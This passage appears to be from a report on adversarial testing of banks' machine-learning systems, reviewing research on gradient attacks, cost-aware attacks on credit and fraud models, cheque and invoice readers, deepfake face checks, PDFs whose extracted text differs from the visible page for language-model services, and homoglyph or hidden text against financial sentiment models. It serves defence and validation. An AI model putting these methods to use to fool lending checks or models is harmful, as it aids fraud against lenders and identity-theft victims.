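How much a bank loses by choosing its own tests depends on what those tests can find. In the simplest form of sensitivity analysis, the validator changes one input, leaves the others alone and records the change in the score. In the three-feature example, shifting a single feature by 0.12 standard deviations in the direction that helps the applicant adds 0.144 points for income, 0.096 for credit use or 0.06 for time in the job. The declined applicant needs 0.30 points, so no single change of this size reverses the decision, and a validator who looks only for reversals finds none.

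The three effects add up to exactly 0.30. For any linear score, the validator can find the worst case by adding the absolute values of the separate effects. A bank that already does sensitivity analysis on its scorecards could therefore get the adversarial result with a few minutes of extra work.

Adding up the effects of individual features gives the wrong answer when the features interact. Suppose a model approves only people who earn over £32,000 and have spent more than two years in their job. An applicant with £31,000 and 23 months fails both conditions. Raising both figures gets her the loan, but raising either one alone changes nothing, so an analysis of each feature separately would suggest that neither matters to her case. Models made of many decision trees, which are common in lending and fraud detection, can contain thousands of such combinations that someone has to search for.

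Validators also run stress scenarios, such as raising unemployment by four percentage points and cutting house prices by 30%, to see how the predicted losses on the loan book respond. This tests what happens when conditions worsen for many borrowers at once. It is a poor test of how one applicant could influence the model through the answers on a form, because an applicant can report a combination of income, savings and job history that no recession would produce.

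A search for weak segments is more useful against attackers. The validator divides the test records into groups, such as self-employed applicants with short credit histories, and looks for groups in which the model makes unusually many mistakes. An attacker might succeed by imitating someone in such a group. But if no past applicant gave a certain combination of answers, the validator has no error rate to measure, and the model's behaviour for that combination may be close to arbitrary.

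### Random noise and a deliberate search

A noise test adds small random errors to the inputs and counts how many decisions change. Its limits are easiest to see in a linear score with 100 features, all with weights of size w, where each feature can move by at most e. Someone who knows the signs of the weights moves every feature in the helpful direction and shifts the score by

100 × w × e = 100we.

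If each feature instead moves up or down by e at random, independently of the others, most of the movements cancel. The average shift is zero. Each feature contributes a variance of w²e², the variances add up to 100w²e², and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum:

√(100w²e²) = 10we.

The deliberate search therefore moves the score ten times as far as a typical random trial. This ratio is the square root of the number of features, so it grows as features are added. The table gives the chance that one random trial raises a declined applicant's score to the cutoff. A deliberate search with the same budget reaches the cutoff in every row.

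| Distance below the cutoff | Chance that a random trial closes it |
|---|---|
| 10we | 18% |
| 20we | 2.8% |
| 30we | 1 in 570 |
| 50we | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 100we | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A validator who ran 10,000 random trials on an applicant scoring 50 below the cutoff would almost certainly see no reversals, and might record the decision as stable.

These figures assume that the attacker controls all 100 features, which a loan applicant never does. An attacker who controls k features can shift the score by at most kwe. If k is 10, random noise across the whole record produces a shift at least that large in the attacker's favor in 18% of trials. The noise test may therefore give fair warning of the danger to a lender that gets most of its data from a credit bureau, but it gives almost none for a selfie check, in which the attacker controls thousands of pixels. The comparison also assumes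 that the attack and the noise have the same e, but a dishonest applicant may misstate her income by far more than a typing error would.

It also matters whether the errors are independent. Suppose the credit bureau changes how it reports balances, and 25 of the features depend on balances. If the change moves all 25 by e in directions that raise the score, they add 25we to the score, while independent noise in the other 75 has a standard deviation of about 8.7we. This is an ordinary data fault, not an attack, but a validator who adds independent errors to the features will probably miss it. A better noise test also moves related features together.

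### Ordinary mistakes

Supporters of flexibility can reply that testing with random noise measures the danger banks meet more often. Clerks mistype incomes, credit files go out of date and systems drop fields. These errors can affect any customer, while few customers attack a model. A validator with limited time may do more good by checking how the model handles a missing field than by looking for a combination of answers that nobody will submit.

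How far this is true depends on the number of attackers and the cost of each mistake. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year, data errors reverse 1% of its decisions, and 200 applicants attack the model, 60% of them successfully. Data errors then cause 1,000 wrong decisions and attacks cause 120. But random errors mostly reverse decisions close to the cutoff, where a loan roughly breaks even, so each mistake might cost the lender only £100. An attacker can get a much worse application approved, which might cost the lender £4,000. On these invented figures, data errors cost £100,000 a year and attacks cost £480,000.

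With 20 attackers instead of 200, the attacks would cost £48,000 and data errors would be the larger problem. The lender's fraud department may have a reasonable idea which number of attackers is closer, but a rule-writer does not. This is the best reason to let the lender decide how to divide its testing effort. But the calculation includes only the lender's own losses, so it would give the wrong answer for an identity check whose failures mainly hurt other people.

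### Validators or the security team

A bank might agree that someone should attack its models but think the security team should do it. Security staff attack systems professionally and have the tools and permission to probe live ones. Some American supervisory material also tends to treat AI threats as a security matter. The OCC's November framework treats attempts to manipulate AI agents, for example through instructions hidden in text, as a cybersecurity concern, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The FDIC has asked how its IT examinations should assess banks' response to AI threats, as FedScoop reports in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The law firm Polsinelli advises banks to have security teams test whether their controls can withstand AI-specific threats, according to PYMNTS's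 *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*.

Lying on a loan application doesn't require unauthorised access, so testers who look only for such access could miss it. The fraud department would recognise the lie but might not know how much it changes the model's score. Validators can use the model's weights to calculate which lie would do the most damage, but few of them know from experience how applicants forge documents such as payslips.

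If these teams work separately, they can miss a weakness even when each does its job. The security team checks that nobody can upload a malicious file through the payslip page. The validator raises the income in a data table, sees the decision change, and notes that the payslip check will prevent this. The fraud department reviews a sample of payslips a month later. No team has tested the system with a forged payslip showing the income needed to change the decision.

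Elena Marova of Moody's, which advises banks on these matters, argues in *One inventory, one lifecycle* that banks should extend their existing model governance to AI because separate frameworks create fragmentation and blind spots. She is writing about AI models in general, but the payslip is the kind of gap she means.

It makes most sense for the validator to be responsible for adversarial testing and for specialists to do much of the work. The validator decides whether the model needs such testing and agrees the threat model with the security and fraud teams. She can run the calculations that use the model's weights, while security staff or outside testers handle forged documents and live systems. This arrangement is compatible with the April guidance, in which the agencies advise banks that use outside help to oversee it and use the results in managing model risk. The people who approve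 the model also need to see the results. If the security team reports a successful attack only to the head of IT, the bank may approve the model without knowing about it.

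## The case for testing only attacks that would pay

Some security researchers argue that adversarial testing should start from a plausible attacker, someone who would gain from fooling the model and has no easier way to get the same result. On this view, a bank can ignore an attack that costs more than it earns. But because few attackers have any reason to keep their changes to the input small, the bank should also test large, obvious changes, which many laboratory tests leave out.

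### Rules that fit an attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) report in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules. The attacker receives an input picked at random, may change it only within a fixed mathematical distance, and wins if the model errs. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes too small for a person to notice, but found no convincing example. Spammers, for example, can write whatever gets through the filter, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera.

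Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that someone alters subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier and needs no knowledge of machine learning. They also consider a banking attack that other researchers had suggested, in which a forger alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. They reply that a teller who compares the image with the transaction will see the mismatch and reverse the payment, so the criminal may do better with ordinary forgery.

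They also describe an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and waits for the model to make one of its usual mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud ring applies for accounts with 1,000 stolen identities and the bank's model misses 2% of them, so the ring gets 20 accounts. The bank then retrains the model to resist small changes, and its ordinary miss rate rises to 3%. The ring now gets 30 accounts, but a test that used only altered inputs would show an improvement.

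Gilmer and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier that had the best available defence against small pixel changes. When they altered only the background, by any amount, people could still read the digits, but the classifier's robust accuracy fell to zero. When they drew lines across the digits, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Similarly, a credit model that withstands shifts of 0.12 standard deviations may still fail when an applicant reports double her actual income.

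### How known attackers work

Many laboratory attacks use gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to a small change in each input. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real firms to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small subset of the others the researchers found tricks known for decades.

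This sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A page that fooled it completely would have passed as legitimate and never reached the researchers. In their abstract, Apruzzese and colleagues claim "abundant real-world evidence" that attackers use simple tactics. They are more cautious in their conference slides, where they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

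They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise states that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

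These findings concern how attackers search, but an attacker who guesses can still find an input that fools the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that such an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, as in a gradient attack but with less guidance. It is therefore reasonable for a validator to spend an hour using gradients to find an input that might take attackers a year to guess, as long as she then asks whether anyone would bother to submit it.

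### Putting a price on each change

To answer that question, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace distance with money. Let c(x, x′) be what the attacker pays to turn record x into record x′, and g(x) what a success is worth. The attacker's return is

u = g(x) − c(x, x′),

and the attack goes ahead only if u is at least τ, the smallest profit that makes it worthwhile. The attacker will therefore spend up to g(x) − τ. If τ is £100, that is £300 on a £400 payment and £4,900 on a £5,000 payment. An ordinary perturbation budget would be the same for both.

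The search starts from the original record and tries every permitted change to a single feature. It keeps the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar, and repeats until the decision flips or the budget runs out. Because the search needs only the model's scores, it also works on models made of decision trees. Against a neural network trained on fraud data, it succeeded more often and at lower cost than a gradient attack adapted to the same prices.

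The fraud data covered about 600,000 transactions. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change three features and set prices for the changes, based partly on criminal marketplaces: $0.10 for the type of device, $0.20 for the email domain and $20 for a different type of payment card. With a $10 budget, enough for the first two changes, the attack succeeded 45% of the time, averaged over three kinds of model. With $30, enough for all three changes, it succeeded 57% of the time. The success rate was 56% when the attacker could spend no more than the transaction was worth, so nearly every successful attack was also profitable.

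The result was very different for a model that detects automated Twitter accounts. With a budget of $10,000, the attack succeeded 85% of the time. When the attack could cost no more than the account was worth, which the researchers based on its number of followers, it succeeded 22% of the time. A test with the $10,000 budget would have overstated the threat from profit-seeking attackers about fourfold.

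For home loans, the researchers used records of about 300,000 applicants and assumed that an attacker could change 28 of 33 features. Applying on a different weekday cost $0.10, temporarily transferring a car to someone else's name cost $100, and a fake diploma cost $1,000. The average profit per attack was between $400,000 and $600,000, because they counted the whole loan as the gain. That is reasonable for a fraudster who disappears with the money, but it greatly overstates the gain to a borrower who intends to repay. Because the gains are so much larger than the costs, requiring an attack to be profitable rules out very few attacks.

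Kireev and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked records. On the loan data, training against a fixed budget did little to stop profit-seeking attackers, and in one setting it increased their profit. Training that tied the attacker's budget to the value of each loan worked better. Even a version aimed only at attackers who wanted a $1 million profit cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

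This approach depends on the defender's estimates of what each change costs the attacker and what a success is worth, which the researchers call their main limitation. Underestimating the cost of changes is safe, since a model that resists attacks at one price also resists them at a higher one. If the defender overestimates it, the tester dismisses attacks that do pay.

The researchers also leave queries out of the attacker's costs, although their search can need thousands of them, each returning a numerical score. A loan applicant can apply perhaps three times and gets only a yes or no each time. The researchers also count any feasible change that flips the decision as a success, even one that makes the applicant a better risk, so their success rates can include approvals that a lender would be happy to give.

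### The approach applied to one loan

The applicant with the three-feature score, who is 0.30 points short of the cutoff, shows how prices change a test (all sums here are invented). She can close the gap with a £150 forged payslip that raises her stated income by £5,000. She can pay an accomplice £400 to pose as her employer and confirm a longer time in the job. She cannot misstate her credit use, but for £60 she can borrow from a relative to pay down her card for a month, which hides the debt from the credit bureau without changing her true risk.

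An applicant in her position might intend to repay the loan, even though her risk is too high for this lender. Approval would save her £200 compared with a more expensive loan elsewhere. Another applicant in the same position might plan to take £5,000 and never repay it.

| Way to close the gap | Change in standard deviations | Price | Return to the borrower | Return to the fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
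| Pay down the card for a month | 0.375 | £60 | £140 | £4,940 |
| Forge a payslip | 0.25 | £150 | £50 | £4,850 |
| Hire a false employer | 0.60 | £400 | −£200 | £4,600 |

A test that allowed one feature to move by up to 0.3 standard deviations would find only the forged payslip. It would miss the cheapest attack, lowering the card balance, because the change is too large, even though nobody at the lender would find it suspicious. A test based on returns finds two attacks that pay the borrower and three that pay the fraudster.

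Testers can use the same calculation to value a compensating control. If the lender starts to get income figures directly from employers' payroll systems, faking one might cost £1,000. The borrower would then lose £800 and give up, but the fraudster would still make £4,000. A tester who considered only the borrower would therefore approve a control that does not deter the fraudster. If the lender instead inspects payslips and refuses the forgeries it spots, a £150 forgery becomes unprofitable for the fraudster only when the lender catches more than 97% of forgeries, since a 3% chance of £5,000 is worth £150.

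### What criminals have done to financial systems

The best-documented attacks are on face verification. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. In one entry, criminals defeated the face check of a Chinese tax system. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, they used an app that replaced the phone's camera to feed a generated video into the check. They could then issue false invoices in other people's names. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the proceeds at $77 million.

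Another entry, from October 2024, covers ProKYC, a tool on sale to criminals who want to open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and similar firms. According to PromptRiskDB, the tool makes a fake identity document and a matching selfie video. The entry shows that someone was selling the tool, but not how many accounts its buyers opened.

A third case was a test rather than a crime. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that in December 2025 ATLAS published an attack in which staff at the biometrics company iProov used widely available face-swapping tools to get past a mobile identity check in a test environment. iProov has a commercial interest in publicising such threats, but its test suggests that the attack needs no rare skill.

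All three cases used deepfakes, which are generated images or videos of a person and can fool a human guard as well as a model. To make an optimised adversarial example, the attacker would instead start with their own face and search for a pattern of changes that makes the model classify it as the victim's, while a guard would still see the attacker. The video also reached the system from software instead of a camera, so checking its source might have stopped it however good the face was. A bank that tested its face model only with small pixel changes could get an excellent result and still be open to all three attacks.

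Forged documents raise a similar problem. Software may read a forged payslip correctly and pass a false income to the credit model. The forger exploits the model by choosing the right number, and the payslip gets that number into the system. Simple rule-avoidance, such as splitting a cash deposit to avoid the report that American banks must file above $10,000, involves no model.

Trial and error against fraud filters falls between guessing and optimisation. Criminals commonly test stolen card numbers with small purchases to see which cards still work, and may also learn which payments the filter lets through. Any evidence that they search a filter systematically would be in banks' logs of declined payments, which outsiders rarely see. Facebook evidently expects similar probing of its spam detection on a large scale, since, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first of its several layers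 are meant to block attackers who send many trial messages.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases from ATLAS and the research literature and concluded that safeguards outside the model would have been enough in most of them. For the Chinese tax system, they suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. They advise most companies against paying for robust models, but make an exception for banks, where the possible rewards make attacks a continuous threat. A bank that cites their paper as a reason not to test would be ignoring this exception.

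Surveys of firms measure readiness better than they measure attacks. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 sample of 28 companies in 11 industries, six of which were ready to assign staff to making models robust. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Neither figure is specific to finance, and both are several years old. They also do not show how common attacks are. Firms may neglect the problem because attacks are rare, but a firm that is not equipped to protect a model is also unlikely to notice when someone fools it.

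### How much an empty record proves

The lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence when successful attacks are hard to see. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. The researchers had these messages only because recipients had recognised and reported them. Evasion of a credit model goes unreported because the lender sees only an ordinary default.

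Suppose each successful evasion has a 1% chance of being recognised and made public. After 100 evasions, the chance that the public record contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000. On these invented figures, an empty record would be good evidence that there had not been thousands of successful evasions, but poor evidence that there had not been dozens. If the chance of publication were 1 in 10,000, the record would still be empty about 90% of the time after 1,000 evasions.

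The record can show even less about whether attackers use gradients, because a bank doesn't see the calculation behind an input. An applicant who used a stand-in model to calculate the best false income submits the same form as one who guessed it.

### When attacks become cheaper

Attack prices also change. A sophisticated attack can be expensive to develop and cheap to repeat. If it costs F to develop and someone uses it n times, the return on each use is

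g − c − F/n.

An attack that costs £50,000 to develop and earns £4,000 per use, after other costs, becomes profitable on the thirteenth use. A lone applicant would never pay to develop it, but a seller with hundreds of customers could. ProKYC already works this way, and its buyers do not need to know how to make a deepfake. Testers who consider only the attacks one applicant could afford to develop will therefore underestimate what that applicant could buy.

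AI tools may reduce both F and c. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) forecasts that within 12 to 15 months advanced tools will be more widely available, face swaps will be better, attacks that replace the camera feed will be more scalable, and financial services will increasingly be a target. Even a modest fall in price can change a test result. If a cloned voice could play the false employer for £50 instead of £400, the borrower in the loan example would gain £150 from an attack that used to lose her £200, even though the model and the lender's checks had not changed.

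Raff and colleagues expect that as companies close off the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet. A test built around last year's typical fraudster will soon miss both the attacks that have become the easiest option and those that are new.

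Some attackers do not want money. A hostile state might try to make a fraud filter block thousands of legitimate payments, and would accept a loss on every one. For a payment system that many people depend on, a tester would need to base the attack budget on what such an attacker could spend.

These objections mostly concern how testers use prices. A tester who records only that an attack "would not pay" has to start again when prices change. If she instead records the price at which the attack would start to pay (£200 for the borrower's false employer), the bank can check that figure against what criminals are charging the next time it reviews the model.

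## Can an image, document or text that looks normal change the result?

Researchers have changed the output of cheque readers, invoice readers, face-matching services and financial language models with inputs that most people would probably accept as normal. This is uncertain because the researchers usually focused on measuring the model's errors and barely measured people's reactions.

### Finding the change with a gradient

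An attacker with full access to a model starts from its loss, L(x, y), a number that measures how far the output for input x is from the true answer y. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced a simple attack that uses it, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

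The sign keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The same calculation, applied to a linear score, moved each of the loan applicant's features by 0.12. In the 2014 experiments, one network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, such as a higher amount on a cheque, instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of L(x, t). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as one step in a search, within the budget, for the image the model is most likely to classify as t.

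A single step is quick but crude, because the gradient describes the model only near the starting image. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π returns it to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Four upward steps take it to 208. Further upward steps leave it there, but it can come down again if the gradient changes sign.

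Both methods look for the most damage within a fixed budget. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), instead looked for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where x + δ is a valid image.

The function g is the margin by which the highest-scoring competing answer still exceeds t, and it is zero once t scores highest. The search barely alters the image if c is too small, because a larger change would add more to the total being minimized than the drop in g would remove, and it alters the image more than necessary if c is too large. The attacker therefore tries several values of c and keeps the smallest change that works. A validator who uses this method gets a distance for each image and does not have to choose a budget beforehand.

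### Attacks from outside

An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and then lowering each pixel and comparing the two scores. For an image of 50,000 pixels, that takes 100,000 queries for one step of the attack. Practical attacks save queries by testing only promising pixels, or by trying random changes and keeping those that help. If the system returns only a decision, the attacker can add noise until the system makes a mistake, then restore the original pixels one by one for as long as the mistake persists.

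A transfer attack needs fewer suspicious queries to the target because the attacker prepares it on a stand-in model. The attacker can train the stand-in on the target's outputs for a set of inputs, as *Breaking BERT* (2025) describes for text classifiers.

Attacks built against one model don't reliably transfer to another, and it is easy to overstate how well they do. Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one document-reading model and gave the altered forms to others. One of these lost 55.5 points of F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses fields or extracts wrong ones, while another lost only 6.7. But random changes of the same kind lowered the same two models' scores by 40.8 and 4.5 points respectively, so most of the damage was not due to transfer. A validator needs that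 comparison before concluding that an attack on someone else's model threatens her own.

### Measuring what people notice

Three distances are common. The L₀ distance is the number of pixels changed, the L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, and the L₂ (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table applies them to an invented 10,000-pixel scan of an amount in black ink on white paper.

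| Change | L₀ | L∞ | L₂ | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every pixel by 2 of 255 grey levels | 10,000 | 2 | 200 | Nothing |
| Move the writing one pixel to the left | 1,500 | 255 | 9,876 | Nothing |
| Add 12 scattered black specks | 12 | 255 | 883 | Dust |
| Turn a 1 into a 7 | 12 | 255 | 883 | A different amount |

Moving the writing produces by far the largest L₂ distance, though nobody would notice the change. The specks and the new stroke that alters the digit score the same on all three measures, but only the stroke changes the true answer.

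How visible a change is also depends on the attack method. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the fast gradient sign method may miss a less visible change because it searches in only one direction.

Perceptual measures are designed to match human vision more closely. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images. Other measures compare how a neural network represents them. Both handle a slight blur or shift in brightness better than a pixel count does, but neither is designed to recognise which strokes make up the amount, so a scan in which a 1 has become a 7 can still score as almost identical to the original. A neural network used for the comparison can itself have adversarial examples.

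Human judges can decide what amount a cheque shows, but their answers depend on the question. Asking them to spot the difference between two scans side by side is a stricter test than a clerk faces, since the clerk sees only the altered scan. Asking how much the cheque is for tests whether people still read the correct amount, and asking whether they would accept it tests whether it looks suspicious. A small panel also provides little evidence, since even if none of 20 judges notices anything, up to 14% of people might, at the usual 95% confidence level.

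### Cheques

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on software licensed from companies that supply cheque readers to most of the major US banks. These systems convert a cheque to pure black and white, so an attacker cannot hide a change in faint shades of grey. One model then reads the amount in figures and another reads the amount in words. The system flags the cheque if the two disagree, so the attacker has to make both models return the same wrong amount.

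The researchers had no access to the models' internals, but the software returned confidence scores. They first flipped pixels to lower each model's score for the true amount. They then chose the wrong amount that now scored highest with both models, and flipped more pixels to push both towards it.

The simplest version of the attack always flipped the pixel that lowered confidence the most. It changed few pixels but left visible specks. A second version flipped only pixels on the edge between black and white, where changes blend into the pen strokes. It flipped more pixels but was harder to see, so a test that counted only changed pixels would have wrongly ranked the first version as less visible.

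The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%), though with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 25%. In one case, the software read a $401 cheque as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both the figures and the words. Balkanski and colleagues report that 76.5% of the successes were high-confidence errors, in which both models assigned at least 50% confidence to the wrong amount. No whole number of cheques out of 19 gives that percentage (13 out of 17 would), so the overall count is safer to rely on.

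In the high-confidence cases, the attack changed an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide. It needed 1,615 queries on average for the figures and 8,757 for the words. An ordinary customer could not deposit a cheque 10,000 times, but someone with a copy of the software could run the queries in private. The researchers submitted image files rather than photographs of printed cheques, but they suggest that a fraudster could do the same by replacing the phone's camera feed, as criminals did in the Chinese tax case.

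The study measured how often the attack succeeded, how many pixels it changed and how many queries it needed, but not whether a bank employee would have noticed the change. It does show that the attack can succeed even when two models check each other. The same researchers found that flipping a single pixel in a printed word made a popular open-source text reader return a different English word for about half of 100 four-letter words.

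### Invoices and PDF files

More recent attacks target models that answer questions about a whole document, such as what the total on an invoice is. *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, on 1,000 real invoices with five questions each. The researchers altered the invoices using projected gradient descent, with full knowledge of the model and the question. They saved each altered invoice as a file and gave it to an unmodified copy of the model.

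Altering the whole page produced the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted nearly 100% of the time with Pix2Struct and just under 80% with Donut. The other answers mostly stayed the same, so a spot check of the supplier's name might not reveal the change. Altering only a small square in a corner worked almost 100% of the time with Pix2Struct but less than 20% with Donut. Changing two answers at once was almost impossible with Donut.

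Several features of the test limit what a bank can infer from it. The wrong answers were stock phrases such as "Unclear", although the researchers expect the method to work for amounts too. Both models are small, and on unaltered invoices their answers scored only 51 and 41 out of 100 for similarity to the correct ones. Pintore and colleagues describe the whole-page changes as imperceptible, but report no test with human judges. For Donut, they let each pixel change by up to 32 of 255 levels, which could show up as speckle on white paper. Pixels in the corner square could change by up to 96 levels. The square might pass for a stamp or logo, which invoices often carry, but this would need to be tested with people.

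In the main tests by Nguyen and Le, random alterations to scanned forms lowered the F1 score by 28.9 points, almost as much as optimised ones, which lowered it by 29.2. But the alterations included moving the boxes that mark where each piece of text sits on the page, which a customer uploading a receipt cannot do. They also replaced up to a tenth of the characters. If one of those characters is a digit in the total, the correct answer has changed and the model may be right to return a different one.

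An attacker can also change the text a model reads from a document without changing how the page looks. The PDF format stores the drawing of a page separately from the text that software extracts, and does not require the two to match. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways they can differ. They tested seven commercial language-model services that accept PDFs and found each vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25. A loan officer could therefore approve a contract after reading one figure while the model summarised another.

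The exposure depended mainly on the software that prepares the document, and less on the language model. The same model could receive different text through a vendor's website and through its programming interface. A bank therefore has to test the pipeline it uses, and retest it when the vendor changes the PDF software.

Liu and Ming give "looks normal" an exact meaning for these files: the extracted text must contain no material claim that the visible page lacks or contradicts, and must omit no claim on the page that would change the outcome. A tester can check this by converting the page to an image, reading the text from it and comparing that with the extracted text. The image reader may also be open to pixel attacks, so agreement between the two texts is strong evidence but not proof. The length of the document also matters. One web service appeared to read short PDFs as images but was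 vulnerable on longer ones, probably because it switched to text extraction, so a tester who uploaded only single pages would have missed the weakness.

### Faces

A face-verification system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. To impersonate a victim, an attacker looks for a change δ such that

s( e(x + δ), e(v) ) ≥ t,

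where x is the attacker's photograph, v is the victim's, e produces the list of numbers, s measures similarity and t is the acceptance threshold. The attacker may also want the opposite. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026), which notes the technology's use in mobile payments, describes attacks that stop two photographs of the same person from matching. A fraudster could use one to open a second account at a bank that searches for duplicate customers.

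*Adv-CPG* (2025) tested generated portraits on two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. The portraits were meant to protect people's privacy by making the services match them to someone else. Across 200 source images, the average match score with the wrong person was about 77.5 out of 100 on one service and 63.0 on the other, higher than for earlier methods.

These averages don't show how many portraits would pass a bank's check. If the bank required a score of 80, an average of 77.5 could mean that most of the portraits passed or that none did. The test also used still images, whereas a bank's selfie check usually also looks for signs of a live person.

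Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether an altered portrait looks normal, because a new hairstyle or different make-up changes thousands of pixels without making the portrait look odd. Someone also has to judge whether the portrait still shows the original person. People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, so a fair test would mix the altered portraits with unaltered pairs, some showing the same person and some showing different people, to measure how often the judges err without any attack.

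### Reworded financial news

Changes to text can't be as small as a two-level change in brightness, because an attacker has to replace whole characters or words, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Breaking BERT* sets three conditions for a valid attack on a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The altered text must keep a similar meaning, read fluently and get the same label from a human reader as the original. One altered text in the paper fails because a substituted word disrupts the meaning.

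In an early finance study, *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), replacing one word in a quoted tweet increased a simulated portfolio's losses by 32%. In *Battle of Transformers* (2024), Leippold and Turetken used the general-purpose model GPT-4o to reword whole sentences. A substantial share of the rewordings changed the labels given by FinBERT and FinGPT, two models built for financial text.

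The study appeared in a journal in 2026, and the blogger tommijohnsen gives its figures in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*. On sentences from a standard collection of financial news, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. On two other collections, FinBERT's label changed for about half the sentences. The blogger calls this a black-box attack, while Leippold and Turetken call it white-box in their abstract. The difference hardly matters for FinBERT, since anyone can download a copy.

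According to the blogger, GPT-4o also checked whether each rewording had kept the original sentiment. This check is a weak substitute for a financial analyst's review, especially for sentences close to neutral. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026) found in automatic checks that rewording preserved positive and negative sentiment more reliably than neutral. FinGPT's most common change was from positive to neutral, and in some of those cases the reworded sentence may really have been more neutral. FinBERT more often changed from positive to negative, which is harder to attribute to a real change in sentiment and could make a trading system trade in the wrong direction.

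*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate for attacks using fluent text against financial models such as FinBERT. This is far higher than on the standard collection, where the rewordings changed 30% of labels. The gap may come from a stronger search, a looser standard for what counts as the same meaning, or both. A bank cannot tell which without having people read the altered sentences.

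The harm from a changed label depends on what a firm does with the label, and the change does not necessarily cost anyone money. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) compared twelve sentiment models and found that none had a statistically significant association with the next day's stock returns.

### Text that people cannot see

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) simulated a trading system to measure the financial effect of an attack. The system combined a price forecast with the sentiment of news headlines, and they altered headlines about a stock on a single day in 14 months. In one version, they replaced letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, so that the system failed to recognise the company. In the other, they added text that a web page does not display. The sentiment model FinBERT failed on 99% of the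 first kind and 67% of the second.

The average loss was about 3.5% of the system's total return, and in the worst case the annual return fell by 17.7 percentage points. The system still made a profit, so its owner might not have suspected anything. The attacker has to alter a headline at its source or on its way to the trader, which is harder than posting a comment online. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 practitioners, and the answers supported the researchers' assumptions about how such systems work.

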